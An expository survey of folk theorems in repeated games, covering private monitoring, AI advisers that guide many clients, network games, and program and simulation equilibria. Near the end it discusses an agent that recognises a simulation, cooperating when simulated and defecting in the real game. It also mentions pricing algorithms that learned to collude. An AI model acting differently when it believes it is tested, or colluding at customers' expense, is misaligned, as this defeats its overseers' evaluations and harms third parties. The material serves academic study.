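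*Belief-free* equilibria avoid the updating. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, and Michele Piccione, found strategies that make the other player indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round. For the standard dilemma with 1 per cent errors and δ = 0.9, the following strategy does this:

- Start by cooperating.
- While cooperating, switch to defection with probability 0.116 after a "defection" reading, and otherwise continue.
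- While defecting, switch back with probability 0.116 after a "cooperation" reading, and otherwise continue.

If Bob uses this strategy, Alice gains 1 by defecting in any round, but she can expect to lose exactly as much later because Bob becomes less likely to cooperate. This is true whether he is currently cooperating or defecting, so she does not need to know which. Every strategy is therefore a best reply to Bob's, including the same strategy. If both use it, each averages about 1.99.

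The weakness is that Alice, being indifferent, has no positive reason to randomise as the plan requires. Game theorists often justify randomising by supposing that small, private differences in payoffs decide each choice, but Jehiel and Samuelson note that this justification may be hard to apply here.

The first belief-free folk theorems also required almost perfect monitoring. Matsushima and Yuichi Yamamoto later replaced the single round with a review phase of many rounds, so that players could combine many weak signals into strong evidence. Their method needs independent signals. If the signals were correlated, players could infer from their own signals how the review was going, and a player who was sure to pass or fail would have no reason to keep cooperating. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved without requiring independent signals that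 the folk theorem holds for almost all two-player games with private monitoring if each player has enough possible signals. The players need neither a public coin nor any communication.

Communication can still simplify the problem, because players' reports can give them a shared record even if no one can verify what is reported. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for players who can communicate. It covers payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium and requires that a player's different actions produce different distributions of signals.

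Jehiel and Samuelson suggest that people may cooperate because they reason more simply than these theorems require. In their model, Alice learns how people behave from a record of earlier games that lists actions but not private signals. She sorts the situations in the record by whether anyone had defected yet. In a small example, players cooperated 5/8 of the time when nobody had defected and 1/4 of the time when somebody had. Alice expects Bob to behave the same way, so she believes that defecting would make him less cooperative. She wrongly assumes that Bob reacts directly to actions he cannot see, but this mistake gives her a reason to cooperate.

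### AI systems that advise many clients

Monitoring is harder still when players act through other people or programs. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Jonathan Shaki, Eden Hartman, Sarit Kraus and Yonatan Aumann study a few AI systems that each advise many clients. The clients could be people who consult a language model or software agents that run on one. In advertising, a single platform may already bid on behalf of several companies competing for the same space.

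The clients play many copies of the same game at once. Each game has several roles, such as buyer and seller, and clients meet at random. Every client follows one adviser's instructions. An adviser chooses what fraction of its clients in each role should take each action, and its payoff is the total payoff of its clients. Every adviser knows what share of the clients each adviser has. After each round, an adviser sees the actions in its own clients' games but not who advised the other participants.

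In a single round, shared advice changes nothing if each adviser guides clients in only one role, because the overall pattern of play is always an equilibrium of the original game. An adviser that guides only buyers, for example, never has two clients in the same game, so it has no reason to make one client accept a loss to help another.

An adviser that guides several roles does have such a reason. In the standard dilemma, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If an adviser has a share s of the clients in each role, the other player is also its client with probability s. When the adviser tells a client to cooperate, its clients together therefore lose 1 and gain 2s on average. An adviser with more than half of the clients tells them all to cooperate, even without threats or repetition, and a smaller adviser tells its clients to defect.

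*Who Is Really Playing?* uses a dilemma with different numbers. Mutual cooperation gives each player −2 and mutual defection −4. If only one player cooperates, that player gets −5 and the defector gets 0. One adviser has 90 per cent of the clients in each role, and its rival has 10 per cent. In the only equilibrium, the large adviser's clients cooperate and the small adviser's clients defect:

| Adviser | Instruction | Average payoff per client |
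|---|---|---|
| Large, 90 per cent | Cooperate | 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3 |
| Small, 10 per cent | Defect | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 |

The large adviser's clients do better than the −4 they would get if everyone defected, but the small adviser's clients exploit them and do even better. The paper proves that in any prisoner's dilemma with two advisers, the larger one does worse on average once its share is large enough.

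In other games, size can be an advantage. In a three-player game where those who choose the majority action share a prize, the larger of two advisers always does better because its clients are more often in the majority. In a game with ten roles, any group of exactly four that choose the same action wins a prize. In one equilibrium of this game, an adviser that guides four roles averages 12.25 per role, one that guides five averages about 10, and one that guides a single role averages 0.

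### Finding out which adviser deviated

In the repeated game, advisers can also use threats. If they are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, and each adviser would gain almost nothing by deviating.

The main difficulty is working out whom to punish. In the paper's example, investigators question a planner, a burglar and a driver after a heist, and each names one of the other two. If each is named once, all three go free with a payoff of 0. If two name the third, the third gets −2.1 and the other two get 1 each. Each of three advisers guides 80 per cent of the clients in one role and 10 per cent in each of the other two roles.

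The advisers can agree that planners name burglars, burglars name drivers and drivers name planners, so that everyone goes free. In a single round, an adviser could gain by changing some of its instructions. If 1 per cent of burglars name the planner instead of the driver, the adviser with 80 per cent of the burglars is an obvious suspect, but either of the others could be responsible. The theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes a finite number of actions, but an adviser can divide its clients in infinitely many ways.

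The solution is to inspect one adviser at a time. Play proceeds in long blocks of rounds, and in each block the advisers follow a schedule that produces the agreed payoffs. The inspected adviser also carries out secret tests. In a small fraction of rounds, chosen at random, it departs from the schedule and tells all its clients in each role to take one particular action. At the end of the block, the advisers check the record:

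1. If the actions in any round departed from the schedule by more than the inspected adviser could have caused alone, someone else must have deviated too. The advisers clear the inspected adviser and inspect the next one.
2. Otherwise, they count the rounds that departed from the schedule. If there were more than three times as many as the tests should have caused, they hold the inspected adviser to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds and then inspect it again.
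3. If neither happened, they start another block with the same adviser under inspection.

Suppose the advisers are inspecting the adviser that mainly guides planners. It also guides 10 per cent of the burglars, so by itself it can make at most 10 per cent of burglars name the planner. If it does this as a test in the same round that a rival makes another 1 per cent name the planner, the total is 11 per cent, which shows that someone else deviated.

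The rival does not know when the tests will happen, so if it deviates often enough to gain much, one of its deviations will sooner or later coincide with a test. The inspection then moves on and eventually reaches the rival. An adviser under inspection cannot clear itself, because nothing it does alone can exceed its own limit. It can gain only a little without deviating often enough to be punished. If the tests take up 1 per cent of rounds, for example, it can deviate from the schedule in up to 3 per cent of rounds without being punished.

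The equilibrium is therefore only approximate, since an adviser can still gain a little by deviating rarely. The theorem also does not show that the threats are credible, because holding one adviser to its minmax payoff may lower the others' payoffs. Marie Laclau and Tristan Tomala earlier proved a theorem for a similar kind of monitoring with exact equilibria and credible threats, but it covers fewer payoffs.

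The model also assumes that clients obey their adviser. In the one-round dilemma, a client of the large adviser could raise their own average from −2.3 to −0.4 by ignoring the advice and defecting. To support the assumption, *Who Is Really Playing?* cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which participants agreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 9 of 13 cases. But people who trust a wrong answer don't know it is wrong, and they might still refuse advice that plainly makes them worse off. The assumption is more plausible for simple software agents that carry out whatever instructions they receive.

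It also matters that each adviser maximises the total payoff of its clients. The paper acknowledges that developers usually train current systems to help each user individually. In the one-round dilemma, an adviser that maximised each client's payoff separately would tell all of them to defect. The paper argues that future systems might learn from user feedback to maximise the total, and points out that pricing algorithms have learned to collude without communicating. The pricing example shows that learning can produce strategic behaviour, but not that it would produce this goal.

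Finally, clients cannot change advisers in the model. If they could, the large adviser's clients would have good reason to move to its more successful rival. In the standard dilemma with two advisers, clients would keep leaving the larger one until each had about half. With three or more, it might be that none kept a majority, and in a single round every adviser would then tell its clients to defect.

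## Agents that meet only where their regions overlap

The standard folk theorem assumes that all the players play the same game together in every round, but many agents have less contact than that. Two delivery companies may compete in three cities and never meet elsewhere. A program that buys and sells online may deal with thousands of others, but rarely with the same one twice. Such agents meet only in *overlapping regions*, the parts of a market, network or territory where the actions of two or more agents take effect. Whether they can sustain cooperation depends on how much an agent that betrays another in one region loses elsewhere as a result, and how soon.

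### Two agents that share several regions

Suppose two agents share regions A and B. In A, a defector gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round if cooperation there ends. In B, the gain is 4 and the later loss is again 1 per round. If the agents treat the regions separately, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.5 in A and at least 0.8 in B. But they can agree that a defection in either region ends cooperation in both. The most tempting deviation is to defect in both at once. A defector who does this gains 5 and loses 2 in every later round, so the agents can cooperate in both regions if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

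At δ = 0.75, losing cooperation in one region lowers an agent's payoff by 3 in total. That is 2 more than is needed to deter defection in A and 1 less than is needed in B, so the surplus in A covers the shortfall in B. At δ = 0.6, the surplus is only 0.5 and the shortfall is 2.5, so the agents can either cooperate in A alone or find four more regions like A to sustain cooperation in B.

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied this effect among firms that compete in several markets, where "cooperation" means keeping prices high at the customers' expense. They also showed that the number of shared markets makes no difference if the markets are identical, payoffs add up across them and everyone sees everything. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, calls this their irrelevance theorem. In ten regions like A, a defector would defect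 in all ten at once, gaining 10 once and then losing 10 in every later round, so the required δ is still 0.5. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact* therefore looks at differences in cost and demand between markets to work out whether linking them would make higher prices sustainable.

Punishing a defection across identical regions can still make cooperation easier to sustain if the regions are not all active at once. Suppose the agents share four regions like A, and one of them, chosen at random, is active in each round. If a defection ends cooperation only in its own region, the defector loses 1 in a quarter of later rounds on average, and δ must be at least 0.8 to sustain cooperation. If it ends cooperation in all four, the defector loses 1 in every later round, and δ only has to be at least 0.5.

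Agents can also choose where to overlap. In *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, Byford and Gans (2014) modeled firms that can enter and leave markets, and found that firms can collude by staying out of each other's territories. Two agents that never meet may therefore be following an agreement to stay apart.

Suppose two AI agents negotiate with each other over computing time, data access and delivery dates on behalf of two companies. They can link these negotiations only if each recognises the other in all of them. If a separate copy handles each negotiation and the copies share no records, the incentives within each negotiation must be enough to sustain cooperation there.

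### When punishment comes late

With more than two agents, those who could punish a betrayal may not have seen it. Suppose punishment begins d rounds after the betrayal instead of in the next round. The losses are then worth l(δᵈ + δᵈ⁺¹ + …), so an agent that can gain g once will comply if

$$g\;\le\;\frac{\delta^{d}\,l}{1-\delta}$$

With d = 1, this is the ordinary condition for grim trigger. The formula fits an agent that has a single chance to cheat someone and risks losing the trust of its regular partners. An agent that can go on cheating until the punishment arrives collects g in each of the d rounds, and the condition becomes stricter:

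$$\delta^{d}\;\ge\;\frac{g}{g+l}$$

With g and l both equal to 1, the two conditions require these values of δ:

| Rounds until punishment begins | δ needed if the agent can cheat once | δ needed if it can keep cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.993 |

In a network, the time that news of a defection takes to spread depends on the defecting agent's position. Wolitzky describes a model in which each agent chooses how much effort to make, and effort lowers the agent's own payoff but raises everyone else's. Agents see only their neighbours' efforts and don't learn about the others from their own payoffs, which might arrive only when the game ends. An agent that stops making an effort gains in every round, but loses the benefit of each other agent's effort once the news reaches that agent. In equilibrium, an agent's average effort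 can't exceed the level at which this gain equals these losses. The agents can reach that level if each stops making an effort after seeing a neighbour do less than its share.

In a simple example, three agents are in a line, each sees only its neighbors, and each agent's effort benefits each of the others by the square root of that effort. With a discount factor of δ = 0.4, the middle agent can sustain an effort of about 0.49 and the end agents about 0.38. The end agents do less because news of their shirking takes two rounds to reach the agent at the other end. If all three could see one another, each could sustain 0.64.

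Physical distance also causes delay. Suppose two agents are D light-years apart and each values next year at 0.99 of this year, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends. If one starts to defect in its own neighbourhood, the news takes D years to reach the other, and the response takes another D years to come back. The defector therefore discounts the punishment by a factor of 0.99 to the power 2D, as if each round of the game lasted 2D years. When g = l, cooperation requires this factor to be at least 0.5, so the agents can be at most about 34 light-years apart. At 100 light-years, their effective δ is only 0.13. Shorter rounds usually help cooperation, but they would not help here because the wait would be just as long.

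Signals between agents on Earth travel fast, so the delay in responding to cheating comes mostly from detecting it. If a company audits its purchasing agent once a quarter, the agent can cheat for up to three months before anyone responds, however quickly it and its partners compute.

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates agents whose regions grow until they overlap. The agents are civilisations on a square map, and each can observe and attack others only within a radius that depends on its technology. A civilisation halfway up the technology scale can reach 10% of the map's width, and one 90% of the way up can reach more than 60%. Selfish civilisations always produced a warlike universe. Even civilisations that preferred not to destroy others sometimes attacked first, because they were unsure what a growing neighbour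 would later want.

This result is consistent with the folk theorem because an attack in the simulation destroys a weaker target, which then cannot punish the attacker. Attacks and observations also happen without delay. Delay weakens the threat of punishment, but Kuusela and Roy mention an argument that real delays might also deter attacks, since the target could grow stronger than the attacker before the attack arrives.

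### Which networks can support agreements

If an agent's payoff is the sum of separate dilemmas with its neighbours, each pair of patient neighbours can enforce cooperation on their own. Enforcement by pairs is not enough when an agent's action affects others who never see it, or when punishing the agent takes several others acting together. Those who saw the action then have to tell the rest, and they may have reason to lie.

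*Communication in repeated games with private monitoring* (Ben-Porath and Kahneman, 1996) assumes that players can make announcements that everyone hears. Patient players can then sustain the individually rational payoffs if at least two others observe each player. If one observer lies, their report conflicts with the other's, whereas nobody else could tell whether a single observer's accusation was true.

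Sometimes an agent can tell that another agent deviated but not which one. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau 2012) models players who see only their own payoffs, which depend on what they and their neighbours do, and who can send messages to anyone. Any deviation changes the payoff of each of the deviator's neighbours, but a neighbour may not know who deviated. If player 1 suspects either player 2 or player 3, it needs to hear from someone who is a neighbour of only one of them. Suppose player 4 is a neighbour of player 2 but not of player 3. If player 4's payoff also changed, player 2 deviated, and if not, player 3 did. Player 4 might lie, so the equilibrium strategies also require a player who has deviated to confess.

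A folk theorem holds in this setting if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, leaving aside any link between the two themselves. A ring of five or more players meets this condition, but a ring of four does not because opposite players have the same two neighbours. A network in which everyone is linked to everyone also fails, so adding links can make it harder to identify a defector. A hub with several agents that deal only with it fails too. For example, a platform that sees only its total losses could not tell which of its AI suppliers had skimped on its work.

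If agents can send messages only to their neighbours, news has to pass through intermediaries. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, proves that when players observe their neighbours' actions, a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is *2-connected*, meaning that it stays connected if any one player is removed. Laclau (2012), in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, had shown this for four players. A ring is 2-connected because news can travel both ways round, but a chain of three or more agents is not, because any agent in the middle can block or falsify all news between the two sides.

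| Result | What an agent observes | Whom it can tell | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Kahneman | The actions of some others | Everyone at once | At least two others observe each agent |
| Laclau | Its own payoff | Anyone, publicly or privately | No two agents have the same neighbours |
| Benso | Its neighbours' actions | Its neighbours | No single agent's removal splits the network |

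In Benso's equilibrium, the players first pass on the deviator's name while keeping to the original agreement, then punish the deviator, and finally reward those who followed the plan. If a neighbour reports a distant deviation before news of it could have arrived, players can tell that the report is false. Each message also carries a random number, and a player who detects a lie quotes the liar's number when reporting it.

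This reliability takes time, and in a ring of ten players the procedure lasts 119 rounds. If a defector gained 1 per round during that time and lost 1 per round afterwards, the delay alone would require a δ of about 0.994. Benso's theorem shows that a reliable procedure exists, and faster ones may be possible.

When the condition fails, the full range of agreements is out of reach for some payoffs, but some cooperation may still be possible. Evidence can also replace some of the missing links. Wolitzky reports that agents in any network can do as well as if they saw everyone's actions, provided they can exchange a kind of hard evidence that works like money. For example, AI agents in a supply chain might pass along signed receipts that no intermediary can forge, instead of relying on each other's word.

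Third parties also need a reason to carry out a punishment. Wolitzky describes a study by Karlan and colleagues of informal loans in two shantytowns in Lima. Suppose Ana wants to borrow from Jorge, whom she knows only through Carmen. Ana's friendship with Carmen is worth 10 to each of them, and Carmen's friendship with Jorge is worth 3. If Ana defaults, Jorge can threaten to drop Carmen unless she drops Ana. But Ana can keep Carmen's friendship by giving her 3 to make up for losing Jorge's, so she can credibly promise to repay only up to 3. The weakest friendship connecting borrower to lender limits how much the borrower can credibly promise to repay, and the survey data largely fitted this prediction.

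### Strangers who meet at random

In a large population, an agent may never again meet the partner it betrays. Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that cooperation is possible even if agents cannot recognise one another and see only what happens in their own meetings. Everyone starts by cooperating. Once an agent's partner defects, the agent defects in every later meeting. Its later partners do the same, so defection spreads through the population until it comes back to the agent that started it.

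This *contagion* spreads fast. Suppose 1,000 agents meet in random pairs to play the standard dilemma. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, and more than half the population is defecting after ten rounds. With a million agents, reaching that point takes only about ten more rounds. An agent that starts defecting and never stops would earn less than if it had kept cooperating when δ is above about 0.93 for 1,000 agents, or about 0.965 for a million.

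The threat is not always credible. An agent whose partner defects in the first round knows that the contagion has barely begun. If it is patient, it may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread. Ellison solved this by making the punishment milder, for example by using a public random signal that occasionally restarts cooperation. He set the severity so that an agent is just indifferent between cooperating and starting the contagion. Once others are already defecting, there is less cooperation left to preserve, so the agent does better by defecting too.

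Ellison also noted that the scheme would fail if a single "crazy" player always defected. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that no scheme can solve this problem in a large anonymous population. Suppose each agent has some small, independent chance of being a *bad apple* that always defects. As the population grows, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches that of universal defection. This is true no matter how patient the other agents are, and even if everyone sees every action.

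The proof considers an ordinary agent that imitates a bad apple. If there are 50 bad apples, the other agents see what they would have seen with 51. Since they don't know the true number, and 50 and 51 are almost equally likely, they can hardly react to the difference. The imitator therefore does almost as well as a real bad apple. But against the same population, a bad apple earns more than an agent that cooperates, so ordinary agents would prefer to imitate unless they already defect almost all the time.

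Very few bad apples are enough to limit cooperation. In a population of one million that contains 100 of them on average, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound implies that the average payoff in the standard dilemma cannot exceed about 1.16, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated. The argument depends on uncertainty about the number of bad apples, because if everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st would be noticed.

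Agents that recognise their partners can also use grim trigger separately with each one, so a defector ends cooperation only in its own relationships. This requires much more patience than contagion does. Among 1,001 agents, each pair meets only once in 1,000 rounds on average, so a threat to end cooperation with one partner works only if δ is at least about 0.999.

Recognition alone doesn't allow the whole group to punish a defector, because the others have to find out what it did. Wolitzky reports that with bad apples, cooperation still collapses if the same two agents rarely meet within the period they care about. Each meeting reveals one action by one agent, and with a thousand agents to track, the information comes too slowly. If partners gossip before they play, telling each other what they think of everyone else, a folk theorem holds again under fairly mild conditions.

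Random checks can also supply the information. Suppose an auditor examines 10 of 1,000 agents in each round and publishes their actions, and everyone defects from then on against any agent caught defecting. An agent that keeps defecting gains 1 per round until an audit catches it, which takes 100 rounds on average. In the standard dilemma, these audits deter defection if δ is at least about 0.990.

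Online marketplaces use ratings, which can support cooperation among strangers who meet only once. But a trader with a bad rating can often return under a new name. Established traders can discourage this by treating newcomers badly at first. Ratings can also provoke retaliation. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 answered bad ratings with bad ratings of their own. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings.

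Even full information may not be enough if a punishment hurts everyone about equally. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that in large populations with bad apples, cooperation requires some way to hold a defector's payoff below the population average. Suppose agents can work for the common good or shirk. If they can only reward workers with voluntary gifts, cooperation fails, because gifts just transfer money, with a little lost on the way, and a shirker that gives nothing always does better than average. Cooperation can succeed if the group can fine shirkers without their consent.

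Targeted defection can have the same effect as a fine. In the ordinary dilemma, agents that see everything can cooperate with one another while defecting against an uncooperative agent, which leaves that agent worse off than average. But if each act of cooperation also greatly benefits everyone else, the uncooperative agent shares in that benefit, and defecting against it no longer leaves it worse off than the rest.

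An open market for software agents would be an AI example of this case, especially if agents could easily create new accounts. A few badly configured programs that always take the most profitable immediate action would be enough to act as the bad apples, even without malice. AI advisers that each guide many clients also face random meetings, but each adviser sees the outcomes of many meetings at once.

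### Agents that are replaced over time

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a known last round unravels cooperation if the players stay the same throughout, but not necessarily if they retire at different times and others replace them.

Suppose that at any given time two agents work together, and each serves for 20 rounds, the first 10 with an older partner and the last 10 with a younger one. They cooperate in every round except the older agent's last, when only the older agent defects. If either breaks this plan, both defect until the one that broke it retires, and the next pair returns to the plan. Newcomers know what happened before they arrived.

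The younger agent gets 0 in its partner's last round, when it could get 1 by defecting. But if it defected, it would get 1 in each of its remaining 10 rounds, instead of 2 in nine of them and 3 in the last. Without discounting, it would gain 1 and lose 11. The older agent cooperates in its second-to-last round because it would gain 1 by defecting but lose 2 in the last round. Each agent averages 1.95 per round, even though all the agents know when the others will retire.

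*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved a folk theorem of this kind for any stage game, provided that agents serve and overlap for long enough. The theorem needs no condition such as full dimensionality, because the punishers can collect their reward after the defector has gone. Benoît and Krishna also base threats on the ends of agents' lives. In their version, each agent expects unusually good payoffs shortly before it retires and would lose them by defecting.

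Staggered lifetimes can produce average payoffs that no mix of actions could produce in a single round. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, explain that agents of different ages give different weights to the same round, so they can gain by trading early payoffs for later ones. Suppose each agent works for two equal periods and values the second at a quarter of the first. If the newcomer always defects while the older agent cooperates, each agent gets 3 in its first period and 0 in its second, for a weighted average of 3/1.25 = 2.4. No feasible payoffs in the standard dilemma give both players more than 2. This plan isn't an equilibrium, because the older agent would do better by defecting. The extra payoffs disappear as δ approaches 1 with the length of service fixed.

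Successive versions of an AI system could fit this model, for example, if developers replaced different systems at different times. Each new version would need a reliable record of earlier dealings and would have to care about results during its own time in service. Otherwise, the promise of a good final period would give it no reason to cooperate. If every version pursued the same long-run objective, the series would act as one long-lived player, and retirement dates would create no last-round problem.

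## Agents that can read, simulate or resemble one another

In the results so far, a player cooperates because others may learn what it did and respond later. Agents that meet only once have no later rounds. But if they are programs, each may be able to find out in advance what the other will do, by reading its code, running a copy of it or judging how alike the two are. Theorists have proved folk theorems for all three cases.

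### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' code and then chooses an action in the stage game, which is played once. Suppose both players in the standard dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces one that defects, and so gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a game with a single round.

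Economists described this program in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz turned the idea into a general theorem in 2004. The players agree on a strategy for each player, and each program plays its assigned strategy if the other programs are the expected ones. If one program is different, the rest hold its owner to the minmax payoff. The theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), is that with some restrictions to make sure the programs finish running, a program equilibrium can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational.

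The players don't need to be patient, because a deviator doesn't profit for even one round before being punished. The threats don't need to be subgame perfect either. Colin could not credibly threaten to punish Rowena forever himself, but a program he has already submitted will punish a greedy program even if he no longer wants it to. This only works if he can't replace his program after seeing hers.

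"Feasible" has a narrower meaning here than in the repeated game. The programs act once and randomise independently, so they can't take turns. Suppose Ann and Bob send programs to choose their concerts and want equal payoffs. The best they can do is 1 each, by tossing separate coins, whereas a public coin toss would give them 2 each. In the standard dilemma the restriction makes no difference, because independent randomising reaches every payoff that is feasible in the repeated game.

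This construction is fragile because it depends on the exact text of the programs. If two developers write the same rule but name a variable differently, their programs defect against each other. One alternative is a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs cooperate with each other. But proving what a large neural network will do may be impossible in practice.

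### Programs that run each other

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that only needs to run its opponent. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move.

Take an opponent that cooperates with probability q each time it runs. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In the standard dilemma, a player gets 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other cooperates, so the opponent's expected payoff is

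$$1-q+2\big[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\big]=1+2\varepsilon+q(1-2\varepsilon)$$

This rises with q whenever ε is below 1/2, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. At ε = 0.1, it gets 2 by always cooperating and 1.2 by always defecting.

When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. At each step the chain ends with probability ε, so at ε = 0.1 each program sets off nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, and each program before it copies the move it simulated, so both real programs cooperate.

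The chain works like a repeated game in which both players use tit for tat. The innermost simulation is the first round, and the probability of another simulation, 1 − ε, takes the place of δ, so the condition ε < 1/2 matches δ > 1/2. Tit for tat's credibility problem disappears because a player cannot switch to forgiving after submitting the program.

Because the program responds to behaviour instead of text, it treats differently written programs alike if they act alike. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting.

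One simulated run may be too little evidence that another program will cooperate. In a game that Cooper and colleagues use, player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2, which doubles them to 6. Player 2 then either keeps all 6 or returns 4 and keeps 2. Suppose player 1's program tests player 2's program once and sends the money if the test run returns 4. If player 2's program returns the money with probability f, its average payoff is f(6 − 4f). The best f is 0.75, which gives 2.25, more than the 2 from always returning the money. If player 1's program instead runs two independent tests and sends the money only if both return 4, the average payoff is f²(6 − 4f), which is highest when player 2's program always returns the money (f = 1).

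### Three or more programs

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If every program, real or simulated, runs both with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply forever. At ε = 0.1, a program would finish only about 11 per cent of the time.

In some games, a program needs to simulate only one other player, chosen at random. In a three-player version of the dilemma, copying a randomly chosen player sustains cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. This works there because a player who sees a defection can punish everyone by defecting, without knowing who defected first.

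Other games require that knowledge. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If nobody defects or takes anything, each player gets 6. A defector gains 5. The defector loses 3 if the other player retaliates by defecting, and another 3 if player 1 takes it, so both punishments are needed to deter defection. But if player 1's program simulates player 2 and the result is a defection, the simulation doesn't show whether player 2 started it or was retaliating against player 3.

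In Cooper and colleagues' solution, each program first draws at random the number of simulated rounds that came before its own. It then simulates every player in each of those rounds and controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that they act as if they were in that earlier round. The simulations must end because each simulated program has fewer earlier rounds to simulate than the program that started it. The simulations also give the program the whole history, including who defected first.

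If all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, they all count the same number of past rounds. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax level, including payoffs that require a shared coin toss. The method is practical only if the programs store their results. With three players and ten earlier rounds, a program that repeats every calculation runs about a million simulations, most of them duplicates, while one that stores results runs 30.

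The full folk theorem fails without shared random numbers. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and if all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector takes 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers can enforce a split that gives each pirate 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. Since any two pirates can hold the third to 9, the folk theorem would allow 10 each, but the pirates can't sustain that outcome without shared random numbers.

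But each program now draws its own round number, and it detects another program's defection only if it has drawn a later round. Let t be the latest round that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose it defects whenever it reaches round t. If the others respond by defecting too, pirate 1 still gets 14 at least three quarters of the time, for an average of at least 10.5. If they respond with lawyers, both must detect the defection. Pirate 1 gains 4 if either misses it and loses only 1 if both detect it, so pirate 2's program must reach round t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. By the same argument, a defection by pirate 2 then requires pirate 1's program to reach round t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

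This rules out full cooperation among the pirates for any program that always finishes and learns about the others only by running them. But Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared random numbers for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. The standard dilemma and the game with the two possible defectors both have this form.

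### Watching a simulation together

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study agents that watch a shared simulation of their game instead of each simulating the other. If there is only one simulation, the agents still defect, because after watching their copies play the prisoner's dilemma, they know that they are the real ones and that nobody will react to what they do next.

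The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they act, the agents in that simulation watch another, and so on. At each level, the device runs another simulation with probability p, say 0.99, and otherwise prompts the agents to act immediately. The agents see everything that happened in the simulations below them, but they can't tell whether they are simulated themselves. Only the real agents' actions affect payoffs.

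Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a repeated game with δ = p. The deepest simulation is the first round and reality is the last. Counting from 0, the probability that round k is the real one is pᵏ(1 − p), which is also round k's weight in a discounted average. The folk theorem for Nash equilibrium therefore applies, and in the standard dilemma grim trigger sustains cooperation if p is at least 1/2.

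An agent inside the game reaches the same conclusion. However many simulations it has watched, it is real with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.99, defecting has a 1 per cent chance of gaining it 1. There is a 99 per cent chance that it is in a simulation, where its defection leads the real agents to defect and so lowers the payoff it cares about by 1.

The equivalence holds for expected payoffs, but the real game is played only once. If the agents take turns defecting, each can expect about 1.5 before the device starts, but one will get 3 and the other 0.

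Bad equilibria carry over along with good ones. But Kovarik and colleagues point out that simulating an agent normally requires its owner's consent, so they expect owners to use simulation only if it leaves all of them better off than they would be without it. That would rule out outcomes that make any owner worse off, but the gains could still be very unequal.

The argument depends on agents being unable to recognise a simulation. An agent that could recognise one would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a capable agent might always find some experiment that reveals the simulation. Oesterheld's program has the same vulnerability, since it relies on its opponent behaving the same in a test as in the real game.

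### Knowing only how alike they are

Agents rarely have complete access to each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues ask what agents can achieve if each sees only a number that measures how different they are. As in a program game, two developers each submit a policy, which receives the number and chooses an action.

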